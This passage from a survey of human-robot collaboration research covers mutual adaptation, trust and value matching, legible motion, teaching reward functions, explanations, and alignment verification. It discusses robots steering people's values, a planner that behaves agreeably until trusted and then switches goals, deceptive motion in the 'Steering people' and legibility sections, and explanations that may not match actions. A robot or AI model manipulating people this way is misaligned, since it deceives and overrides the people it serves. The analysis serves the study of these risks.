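Human teams often build shared models through cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah adapted the version in which people actually swap jobs, since research on human teams had linked it most strongly to better performance. The person and the robot train in a simulator as follows:

1. The person places screws and the robot drills them according to its current policy. The robot counts what the person does in each situation and updates its expectations.
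2. They swap roles. The robot places screws the way it expects the person to, and the person drills. Each drilling action that the person takes earns a fixed bonus in the robot's reward function.
3. The robot computes a new policy from the updated expectations and rewards, and the cycle repeats.

The designer expresses the robot's initial expectations as a number of imagined observations, which determines how quickly the robot abandons them. For example, if the robot starts with two imagined observations of each of two moves and the person then makes the first move three times in a row, the probability the robot assigns to that move rises from 50% to 5/7, or 71%.

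The 36 participants, all from MIT, first described how they liked to do the job, and the researchers gave the robot a clearly different starting policy. One group trained by switching roles with the robot. The other kept placing screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, which is a standard way to train a robot. Both groups then did the job with a real industrial robot.

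| Measure | Role switching | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Agreement with "Abbie is trustworthy" (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| Agreement with "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
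| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

All these differences were statistically significant. The robot's uncertainty also fell further with role switching among the 28 people who didn't change their preference during training. The paper reports that the person's waiting time fell by 41%, but a drop from 10.17 to 7.19 seconds is 29%. The three timing measures cover only the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, because other preferences involve more waiting however well the pair cooperates.

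The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from swapping roles. A person who takes over the drilling demonstrates the whole sequence they want, while a rating only indicates whether the robot's last action was acceptable. A robot that learned from demonstrations without any swapping might have done as well.

Cross-training also lets the person adapt to the robot, but the algorithm doesn't model this. It treats the person's preferred sequence as the right one. This does no harm with three screws, but in other jobs the robot may have information that shows the person's plan is bad.

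### Insisting or giving way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) considers a person and a robot, HERB, carrying a table out of a room. HERB's sensor points forward, so the job goes better if HERB faces the door. A partner who doesn't know this may want to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

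A robot that always insists gets the better result but may lose the person's trust, and one that always gives way settles for the worse plan. Nikolaidis and colleagues want the robot to insist with people who are willing to change and give way to those who aren't. Their model has four parts:

1. At any moment the person is following one of a few plans, here one for each direction.
2. The person remembers only the last few steps, and compares their own recent plan with the robot's.
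3. At the next step, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability α and otherwise sticks to their own. Nikolaidis and colleagues call α the person's adaptability.
4. The robot can't see α. It starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

The first clash tells the robot nothing, because it has no earlier move to compare with. After that, every refusal to switch makes low values of α more likely. The probability of refusing is 1 − α, so Bayes' rule gives:

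| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance that the person switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |

Suppose the better plan is worth 11, the other is worth 10, and each step the table is stuck reduces the value of finishing by 3%. Giving way immediately is worth 10. Insisting for one more step and then giving way if necessary is worth 0.97 × (10 + p), where p is the chance that the person switches. This is more than 10 only if p is above about 0.31, so the robot should insist at first and give way after one refusal. If the better plan were worth 15, the robot should give way only after five refusals.

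HERB's policy comes from a partially observable Markov decision process with 3,670 states, which accounts for all future steps at once. In simulations, HERB gives way to a completely stubborn partner after two steps.

In a pilot with 30 people, the model assumed that people remember only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time, like two pedestrians who both step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to their original plan, which the robot had just adopted, the robot wrongly inferred that the person was willing to adapt. Assuming a memory of three steps solved the problem.

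In the main experiment, 69 people recruited online clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table, and watched videos of the result. The researchers made the worse plan look closer to completion and excluded anyone who preferred the better plan from the start. A third worked with a robot that always insisted on the better plan, a third cross-trained with the robot, and a third worked with a robot that used the new model. In the last group, 57% ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% after cross-training. Everyone whose robot always insisted ended up using the better plan, because there was no other way to finish.

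People rated the new robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they weren't significantly more satisfied. On a five-point scale, their ratings of its trustworthiness, actions and collaboration were at most half a point worse than after cross-training. These people had little reason to care which way the table faced. Someone with a bad shoulder might have refused for longer, and the robot would have recorded them as stubborn.

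### What people learn from a robot that gives way

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who had seen the robot give way would trust it more and then be more willing to follow it. They tested this with 43 people, who did the table task in two rounds. Trust rose among those who had refused to adapt in the first round, but only 13% of them adapted in the second. These participants had also become more confident in their own plan, since it had worked.

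A further 58 people carried the table and then had to choose a side to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot while carrying the table, 79% refused again. Many expected the robot to give way a second time, and one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Of those who had adapted, only half adapted again. Some who stood firm in the hallway said they were on the correct side, because people should walk on the right.

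So α partly depends on how the robot has behaved, although the model treats it as a fixed trait of the person. The person and the robot are modelling each other, and if the robot's policy is to give way after two steps, the person can easily learn this. Refusing to adapt can then be a good strategy even for someone who cares little about the outcome, just as exaggerating one's values can be when they will be averaged.

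In later work, the person's resistance can vary during the task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) also studies a person and a robot carrying something together. The robot leads by default and follows when the person's preferred path conflicts with its plan and a running measure of the person's stubbornness passes a threshold. It also considers a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. Mahmud and colleagues collected feedback from twenty people in a study, but their evidence for better task performance comes from simulations.

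The robot in these models changes what it does without changing its view of which plan is better. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as two or more parties changing their behaviour or their mental models at the same time, so this counts. But if a partner kept refusing HERB's plan because they knew the floor by the door was wet, HERB would learn only that they were stubborn.

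### Does adopting a person's values help?

In the table task, both partners share a standard by which one plan is better. In the search-mission game, where a robot advises on whether to send in an armoured vehicle, people weigh health against time differently, and no single weighting is correct. Bhat and Shi used this game to test whether a robot should adopt its partner's weighting.

The robot models trust with a Beta distribution, whose average is a/(a + b). Good advice adds a fixed amount to a, and bad advice adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts and the starting values differ from person to person. Advice counts as good if it turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's weights. For example, if a = 4 and b = 2, average trust is 0.67. If good advice adds 1 to a and bad advice adds 2 to b, a good recommendation raises average trust to 0.71 and a bad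 one lowers it to 0.50.

Bhat and Shi compared three strategies:

- The non-learner assumes that the person has the same weights as the robot.
- The non-adaptive learner infers the person's weights from their choices and uses them to predict the person's trust and behaviour, but still plans by its own weights.
- The adaptive learner infers the person's weights and plans by them.

All 54 participants were University of Michigan students, and each played three missions, one with each strategy. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robots started from an estimate based on earlier players' choices, in which most people cared more about health. In the second, with 24 people, the robots started by treating all weights as equally likely.

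| Measure | Informed: non-learner | Informed: non-adaptive | Informed: adaptive | Uniform: non-learner | Uniform: non-adaptive | Uniform: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
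| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed start, adopting the person's weights brought no benefit. The only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the robot had little left to learn, and that its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. If they are right, the adjustments slightly improved the match in values but slightly weakened the shared mental model.

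With the uniform start, the adaptive learner was significantly better on trust, advice followed, reliance and workload. It didn't significantly improve team performance, measured as the share of health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference each player stated before the mission. A player who gave health a weight of 0.7 and finished with 60% of their health and 30% of their time would score 51. The average improvement was less than 6 points and scores varied a lot between players, so 24 players may have been too few to detect it.

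Bhat and colleagues offer another explanation for the performance result. Players could see the drone's estimate of the threat, which was usually enough for them to decide without the robot, so they acted in much the same way with all three strategies. The adaptive learner then gained trust by recommending what they would have done anyway. That makes a robot more pleasant to work with, but agreeing with its partner more often does not necessarily help the partner make better decisions.

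The comparison may also make the adaptive learner look better than it is. In a simulation that accompanied this research, the fixed robot gave health a weight of 0.5. A robot that considers one site at a time recommends the vehicle only if its health weight exceeds a threshold, and that threshold is at least 0.5 even when a threat is certain, so a robot with a weight of 0.5 never recommends it. If the fixed robots in the second experiment had a similar weight, people were comparing the adaptive learner with a robot that repeatedly advised them to enter buildings unprotected, in a town where more than half the buildings contained a threat.

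Starting from a good estimate of what people usually want seems to have mattered more than learning what each person wants. On average, participants trusted even the non-learner in the first experiment (0.73) more than the adaptive learner in the second (0.65), and the non-learner's team scored about 10 points more. Different people took part in the two experiments, so some of this gap may come from differences between the groups. The students were also fairly similar to one another, as Bhat and Shi acknowledge, and an average estimate would probably fit a more varied population less well.

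### Values matter more when the task is risky

Bhat and colleagues simulated the same mission with different levels of danger. When few buildings hid threats, simulated people continued to trust a robot whose weights differed from theirs. When threats were common, mismatched weights greatly reduced trust, particularly when a cautious person had a robot that took risks.

Their experiment with people covered only the higher level of danger, so it doesn't test the claim that mismatches are harmless in safe missions. All its figures are identical to those of the second experiment above, so the two papers appear to report the same 24 participants and provide one piece of evidence between them.

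The simulation also produced a case in which a perfect match led to low trust. Suppose a person and a robot both give health a weight of 0.95. The robot should recommend the vehicle wherever the chance of a threat is above about 5%, which is almost everywhere. In a town where 30% of buildings hide a threat, the vehicle is unnecessary about 70% of the time. The simulated person judges advice by how it turned out, so most of it looks like a waste of time. If good and bad advice count equally, trust falls towards 0.3.

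Bhat and colleagues conclude that full alignment may not be best with extremely cautious people, and suggest looking for a middle ground between the person's weights and the robot's. But in this example, the robot would win the person's trust by giving bolder advice that is worse by the person's own values. The problem is that the person judges advice by how it happens to turn out, and it would be useful to know how many real people do that.

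### Mistaken people

People can also be wrong about facts. They may guide a robot arm to a grip that can't hold the object, or stack something heavy on something fragile. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues study this in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), using a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The joystick input is only a request, and the robot controls all of the arm's movement, so a robot designed only to complete the task would ignore the person completely.

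The researchers therefore gave the robot a penalty for heading towards a different goal from the person's. In their experiment, the better of two bottles was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted up to 0.32. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the extra point offsets about three steps of disagreement at the maximum penalty. By setting the penalty, the designer effectively decides how readily the robot overrides the person.

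Each of the 51 participants chose a bottle, and the researchers then designated the other one as better. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the better bottle in the last of three trials. With a robot that followed their preference, only 2 of 17 changed bottles at any point. The robot that always went for the better bottle naturally performed best, but people trusted it less than the adaptive robot. They trusted the adaptive robot about as much as the one that followed their preference. However, the researchers told the groups with the two robots that adapted that the robot "has a mind of its own". They apparently did not tell the third group this, which may explain part of its lower trust.

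*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that teams did better when both sides adapted than when only the robot did, with similar trust, in three settings: carrying objects, moving around people, and steering a robot arm. But in the bottle experiment, participants could not tell why the other bottle was better. The model also does not allow for the robot being mistaken, so a robot with a faulty sensor would steer people towards the worse bottle just as effectively.

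A robot can also use its actions to show the person something they don't know. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, a person and a robot clear a table. The robot doesn't know where one of the bins is, so it may push that bin while reaching for a bottle and knock a second bin and its contents off the table. The person doesn't know this at first. The robot chooses between actions that reveal what it can and can't do and the action that works best given what the person knows so far. In an experiment with people, teams performed significantly better this way than when the robot assumed that the person adapts completely.

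### More than one person

The experiments above pair one person with one robot. If two people and a robot carried the table, the rule of giving way to those who refuse to adapt would favour the more stubborn person. Suppose one person always refuses to switch plans and the other switches readily. The robot would learn this and give way to the first person, and the second would have to follow, even if the robot and the second person had both started with the better plan.

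Adopting people's values is also harder when a robot works with two people. Suppose two players in the search mission give health weights of 0.9 and 0.4, and a building has a 50% chance of hiding a threat. The first player wants to send the vehicle, because their expected loss is 1 with it and 4.5 without it. The second doesn't, because theirs is 6 with it and 2 without it. A robot that used the average weight of 0.65 would narrowly recommend against the vehicle, since the expected loss would be 3.5 with it and 3.25 without it. If the first player then goes in, the robot has exposed the more cautious person to danger to save time for both, because the average counts both players equally regardless of who might get hurt.

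### Steering people

A robot that estimates how willing a person is to change can also use that estimate to push them towards something they don't want. In the first round of the repeated table task, people who trusted the robot more at the start and were less confident in themselves were more likely to adapt. They are probably also the least likely to notice when the robot is wrong.

It matters whether the robot is trying to change a person's beliefs or their values. HERB's partner wants the table out of the room, and would probably agree to turn it round if they knew about the sensor. A player who would rather lose health than time hasn't misunderstood anything, so a robot that insisted until they sent the vehicle everywhere would be replacing their values with its own. A person's satisfaction afterwards wouldn't settle whether this was acceptable, here or in the case of the drinks robot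 that turns a tea drinker into a coffee drinker.

A robot can also use trust to steer a person. Bhat and colleagues describe an earlier planner, by Zahedi and colleagues, that chooses worse but more trustworthy actions while trust is low. Once trust is high enough, it switches to the best actions for the task, even if they look untrustworthy. This is reasonable if the robot has the right goal, but the person can't tell from its early, agreeable behaviour whether it does.

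The non-adaptive learner in the search mission is a mild version of the worrying case, because it learns what its partner wants and uses this to predict their behavior while pursuing its own objective. In the second experiment, it gained hardly any more trust than the robot that learned nothing (0.45 against 0.42). However, it had only two possible recommendations at each site, so it had few ways to use what it had learned.

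## How can a robot show what it is trying to achieve?

A person can object to a robot's goal, or correct what it has learned, only if they can tell what the goal is. To teach the robot well in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person also has to keep track of what it believes. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) point out that people may not be able to do this, and suggest that the robot give feedback on its current understanding. It can do so through its movements, examples of its behaviour, or an explanation of its reward function.

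### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table with two objects left on it. If the person can tell early which object the robot is reaching for, they can take the other one. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what an observer expects once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

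Their model assumes that observers expect robots to be efficient. Every path has a cost C, and an observer who knows the goal expects a path with probability proportional to e^(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. An observer who has seen only part of the movement compares how well it fits each possible goal:

probability of goal G ∝ e^(V_G(start) − V_G(now)) × prior probability of G

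V_G is the cost of the cheapest path to G from a given position. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, which lasts a time T, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal at time t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* defines the cost of a movement as half the squared speed, integrated over time. The lowest-cost path is then a straight line at constant speed, and if the movement takes one unit of time, its cost is half the squared distance.

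Suppose two cups stand 3 units in front of the robot's hand, one of them 1 unit to the left and the other 1 unit to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. When its hand is x units to the right of the centre, the odds in favour of that cup are e^(2x) to 1, however far forward the hand has moved. A straight path moves right slowly. A path that swings out to about 1.3 units and then comes back gives the observer good evidence much sooner:

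| Time elapsed | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight path | Probability of the right-hand cup, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 62% | 84% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% |
| 75% | 82% | 93% |
| 100% | 88% | 88% |

The straight path has a legibility score of 0.65 and the curved one 0.81. But the curved path has a cost of 6.5 instead of 5, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider it about 4.5 times less likely. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. People found motion with a higher legibility score easier to read, both for a dot on a screen and a robot.

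### When exaggeration backfires

In the cup example, the modelled observer's confidence keeps rising as the hand moves right, even after it has passed the cup. At 3 units to the right, the model gives the right-hand cup a probability of 99.8%, but a real observer might wonder whether the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that maximising the score with this cost can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore let the program improve legibility only while the path's cost stays below a limit, β, and call the permitted paths a trust region.

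To find out where the limit should be, they showed people a slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two targets. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the target, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Each of the 297 people in the analysis saw one of seven paths, ranging from the straight line to a path with a β of 320. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight line. The average score was highest at a β of 40 and did not fall significantly at higher values.

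However, viewers of the most exaggerated path either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing. In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa stopped the video halfway and asked for a prediction and a confidence rating. A β of 40 gave higher confidence and more correct answers than either the straight line or a β of 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for the comparison of confidence, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02, so 0.45 is probably a misprint.) Viewers of the most exaggerated path were also much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither target.

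The surroundings also limit what exaggeration can do. If a robot is reaching for the middle of three cups, swinging to either side suggests one of the others, so the straight path is the most legible. Near an obstacle, the method may move the arm closer to it than people expect, to make the goal clearer. For a robot arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa don't know which movements people find predictable, and their earlier research suggests that people differ on what counts as efficient. They suggest learning this from each person's demonstrations, or getting people used to the robot's way of moving.

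In Dragan (2015), *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people did with a robot. Participants also found the collaboration more fluent and gave higher ratings for trust and comfort. The thesis applies the same mathematics to deception. A robot whose goal is the left-hand cup could begin by moving right, and an observer who reasons as the model assumes would reach for the wrong cup.

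### Teaching a trade-off

A passenger in a self-driving car usually knows the destination but not how the car weighs speed against safety. If the car brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle, a passenger who expected it to speed up and merge ahead may be frightened. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), a robot teaches people its trade-offs by showing them examples of its behaviour.

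The method reverses the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the person infers the robot's reward function. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from other cars, acceleration and turning. The passenger knows the features but not the weights, θ, and updates their beliefs about the weights after every example. The robot always drives optimally for its true weights and can choose only the situations in which it shows its driving. It picks these one at a time to raise the passenger's probability for the true weights.

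Which situations it picks depends on how it thinks people learn. Huang and colleagues compared an exact learner with learners who make allowances:

- An exact learner rules out every θ for which the observed path is not perfectly optimal.
- A tolerant learner rules out a θ only if its best path is farther than some distance τ from the observed one.
- A gradual learner never rules out a θ, but multiplies its probability by e^(−λd), where d is that distance and λ sets how quickly the probability falls.

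For example, suppose a passenger thinks a car may be bold, ordinary or cautious, with equal probability, and it is in fact ordinary. On an open road, its path is 5 centimetres from the bold car's and 10 centimetres from the cautious car's. When it merges near another vehicle, the distances are 1 metre and 8 metres. With τ at half a metre and λ at 1 per metre, the probability that the passenger gives to the right answer is:

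| Learner | After the open road | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerant | 33% | 100% |
| Gradual | 35% | 73% |

A robot that assumes an exact learner has no reason to show the merge rather than the open road, although a real passenger would learn almost nothing from the open road. A robot that assumes a gradual learner shows more examples, because a second merge raises the probability to 88%.

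Huang and colleagues tried three measures of the distance between paths: physical distance, difference in reward, and whether the paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead or behind. They chose the values of τ and λ that made the robot show the most distinct examples, rather than fitting them to people's behaviour.

### The driving experiments

The simulation had 21,216 possible situations, each with the car and one other vehicle on a three-lane road. In most of them, the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle, so a passenger would learn little. The remaining situations involved merging, being stuck behind a slower car, or being tailgated, and each had two possible strategies. After seeing the examples, participants picked the car's path from four options in six new situations and rated their confidence in each option from 1 to 7.

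The first experiment had 161 usable participants. The robot that expected an exact learner showed a single example, because one was enough to rule out every other θ. Most of the other robots showed more examples but did not teach much better, and the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03). The best robot expected a tolerant learner who judges by physical distance, and it beat the one that expected an exact learner (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues identified this robot from the results of the same experiment, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

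A further 28 people watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations, which is closer to how a passenger would normally get to know it. The best robot did better than the random situations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

Huang and colleagues then noticed that people who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to conclude that it always merges ahead. They predicted the unseen strategy less accurately than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers therefore made the robot include an example of every strategy. This version significantly outperformed the random examples (p = 0.049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is barely significant and, as the paper acknowledges, is not corrected for testing several hypotheses. The paper also reports a marginal effect of covering every strategy (p = 0.07),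 but its printed test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

The evidence that a robot should show both sides of a choice is therefore only suggestive. It is also a problem for the theory, because a passenger who reasons about weights would not need to see both strategies. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first decide which strategy the car prefers and then consider the details, or may copy its actions without inferring any objective.

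### Examples that contradict expectations

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each example according to what the person has already learned. In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 points for crossing mud. It first takes a two-step detour around a muddy square, which shows that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps. The person may now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. If the next detour would take four steps, the robot goes through the muddy square, and the person learns that crossing mud is no worse than taking four steps.

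The second example is informative because it contradicts what the person expected. Standard methods ignore expectations and compare the robot's path with alternatives that differ by a single action. One such alternative is a route that first avoids the mud and then crosses it, which would make no sense under any weights. Lee and colleagues instead sample weights the person might still believe the robot uses, work out what the person would expect under each, and pick the example that rules out the largest share of the remaining possibilities.

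They tested this online with 216 people, of whom they excluded four as outliers. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three settings and then predicted the robot's path in new situations. Some saw examples chosen by an earlier method and others saw examples chosen by the new one. For half of each group, the examples also introduced the features a few at a time. In theory, all four sets gave the same information in the end. The share of correct predictions was:

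| How the researchers chose the examples | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Earlier method, features a few at a time | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Expectations | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Expectations, features a few at a time | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that considering people's expectations improved predictions on hard tests (44% against 37%) and harmed them on easy ones (83% against 90%), with no overall effect. But the harm on easy tests came entirely from the version that did not introduce the features gradually. In two of the three settings, the researchers had that version choose examples with only 70% of the maximum information, so that it would show as many examples as the others. The harm may therefore be due more to this adjustment than to surprising people. The gain on hard tests was small and only just significant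 (p = 0.048), and people who saw the new examples reported more mental effort.

### Explaining the reward function itself

A robot could tell people all the features and weights in its reward function. Sanneman and Shah compare this with other explanations. Some also describe the reward function, but give only the most important features and weights, or broader concepts that combine several features. Others show behaviour, through whole demonstrations, a summary of the robot's actions in important states, or a breakdown of how an action affects each part of the reward. A full list of weights leaves nothing out, but people may not be able to work out from it what the robot will do. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a robot's behaviour better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

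Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of understanding. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, select its features from a list, choose the best of several paths, or demonstrate the best path. In the tests about features, the score is the number of features and comparisons of importance that the person gets right, divided by the number that either the person or the robot has. Suppose the delivery robot gives most weight to battery charge, then mud, then steps, which makes three features and three comparisons. Someone who names only mud and steps, and knows that mud matters more, gets three of the six right and scores 0.5.

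The demonstration test scores a person's path as 1 − (best reward − person's reward) ÷ best reward. If the best path earns 10 points and the person's earns 8, the score is 0.8. The formula fails for a robot that only loses points. If the best path loses 5 points and the person's loses 10, the person's path scores 2, which is higher than the best path's score of 1.

Sanneman and Shah compared ways of explaining reward functions in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Reward functions with more features were harder to understand and increased people's workload. Giving people the weights directly was effective at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information raised their workload. Explanations using broader concepts helped people understand better than any other method except giving the weights, and they reduced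 workload when the reward function was complex.

Someone has to choose these concepts. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found that the right ones depend on the setting and the user, and *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes generating them automatically as an open problem. Combining explanations can also help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people tried to understand a program that played a strategy game. Only those who saw both what the program was focusing on and which kinds of reward it expected understood it significantly better than people given no explanation.

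### Feeling that you understand

After these lessons, a person may be confident and still predict the robot's behaviour badly. Huang and colleagues designed their score to penalise this by adding the person's confidence for a correct answer and subtracting it for a wrong one. Suppose two passengers each get three of six answers right. One gives a confidence of 7 when right and 2 when wrong, and averages +2.5. The other does the reverse and averages −2.5. People therefore score higher if they know when they are guessing. A higher average may come from better predictions or from better-placed confidence, and the comparisons between teaching methods don't separate the two.

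An honest example can mislead, as it did the passengers who saw only one merging strategy. The car really did merge ahead, and their conclusion was reasonable but wrong. A manufacturer could exploit this by showing an aggressive car only on empty roads, where it drives like any other car.

Lee and colleagues measured prediction and confidence separately. The share of correct predictions fell from 86% on easy tests to 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. Confidence also fell as the tests became harder, with a modest correlation of −0.36. This shows that people had some sense of which tests were hard, but not that their confidence matched their accuracy. For example, someone who rates their confidence 5 out of 5 on easy tests and 4 on hard ones gets the order right, but is still much too confident if they answer only 40% of the hard ones correctly.

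People's opinions of the teaching are a poor substitute for testing their predictions. Lee and colleagues compared two teaching methods and found no significant difference in how informative people rated the examples, although results on the easy and hard tests did differ. Many studies still rely on opinions. LeMasurier (2024) found that people trusted a robot more, and thought it more intelligent, when it explained problems before they occurred instead of afterwards. They also rated its explanations as easier to understand, but this doesn't show that they could predict its next failure. People may prefer a certain kind of explanation, as with the coffee explanations that belief-desire-intention agents gave.

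*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in a large study of people working with software agents, using objective and subjective measures. It found benefits in explanations that describe what would have happened otherwise, and shortcomings in only reporting how confident the agent is.

### Explanations in words

The methods above work best when the robot's reward function has a few features that people can name. Sanneman and Shah note that this may not be possible with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns features that mean nothing to a person. A robot trained this way can still show its behaviour or describe it in words. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) surveys how robots can convey what they have learned, and cites work that uses augmented reality and touch to show a robot's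 inferred goals.

Researchers can test a robot's spoken explanation by asking people to predict what the robot will do. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a study in which participants imagine meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it is doing. The robot has to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of the 12 scenarios it also has to recharge. Participants predict the robot's plan after each statement it makes.

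Some statements about a robot's plan are more informative than others. If the plan involves two of four different objects, one of three doors and a choice of whether to recharge, there are 36 possible plans when the order doesn't matter. Naming one object or saying whether the robot will recharge leaves 18 possibilities, but naming the door leaves only 12. The most informative thing to say first is therefore the door, which is the last step of the plan.

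These statements describe a plan the robot has already made. If a large neural network controls the robot and a language model produces the explanation, the words and the actions may come from separate calculations. A fluent explanation could then make people more confident without improving their predictions. Asking people to predict the robot's actions only in ordinary situations might not reveal this, because they could often guess correctly without the explanation. The test would need situations in which the explanation implies something people would not otherwise expect, such as the delivery robot driving through the mud.

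Explanations can also help people correct a robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes targeted explanations as a way to repair a reward function that doesn't match what the person wants. A bad movement can have several causes, so a robot that could name the features it had learned poorly would tell the person more than one that only failed. But the robot can name only features it already represents. For example, the drinks robot that didn't know its owner orders tea when a certain friend visits could not list that friend as something it was unsure about.

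## How can a robot's learned objective be tested against a person's values?

Sanneman and Shah's tests of understanding check whether a person knows a robot's objective. A person can pass them all and still find that the objective is wrong. To measure how wrong it is, one could compare the robot's reward function with the person's, but directly comparing the numbers in the two functions is unreliable.

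### Why the numbers mislead

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but not the robot's best behaviour. Designers also often use potential shaping, which adds a bonus for getting closer to a goal and a matching penalty for moving away. This changes nearly every reward, but over a whole journey the bonuses and penalties cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the best behaviour stays the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that when all the rewards are tiny, a reward function is numerically very close to its own negative, even though a robot that maximises one will do as badly as possible by the other.

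A robot can behave as a person would like even if it has learned the wrong objective, so watching what it does can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach three places, A, B and C. The person prefers them in that order, but the robot has learned the order A, C, B. It goes to A, as the person would like, until someone blocks the way. Then it goes to C, which the person likes least. Bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because a robot with the right reward function may have failed to learn how to maximise it.

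### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) test whether a robot that follows its own reward function would behave well enough by the person's reward function, without trying to recover the robot's. They compare this to a driving test, with one short list of questions that could be given to any robot.

A robot is approximately aligned, to within a tolerance ε, if in every state

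best total the person could hope for − total the robot achieves ≤ ε,

where the person's reward function measures both totals. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The robot's weights can differ from the person's, and if two actions are equally good for the person, the robot may take either.

Brown and colleagues require that every behaviour that is best by the robot's reward function is also best by the person's. It would not be enough for the person's preferred behaviour to maximise the robot's reward, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere meets that condition and might do anything, since every behaviour earns the same reward.

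Suppose a person gives safety a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, and a robot gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each option has a score for safety and a score for speed, in that order:

| Choice | Value to the person | Value to the robot | Same choice? | Safety weights that give the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
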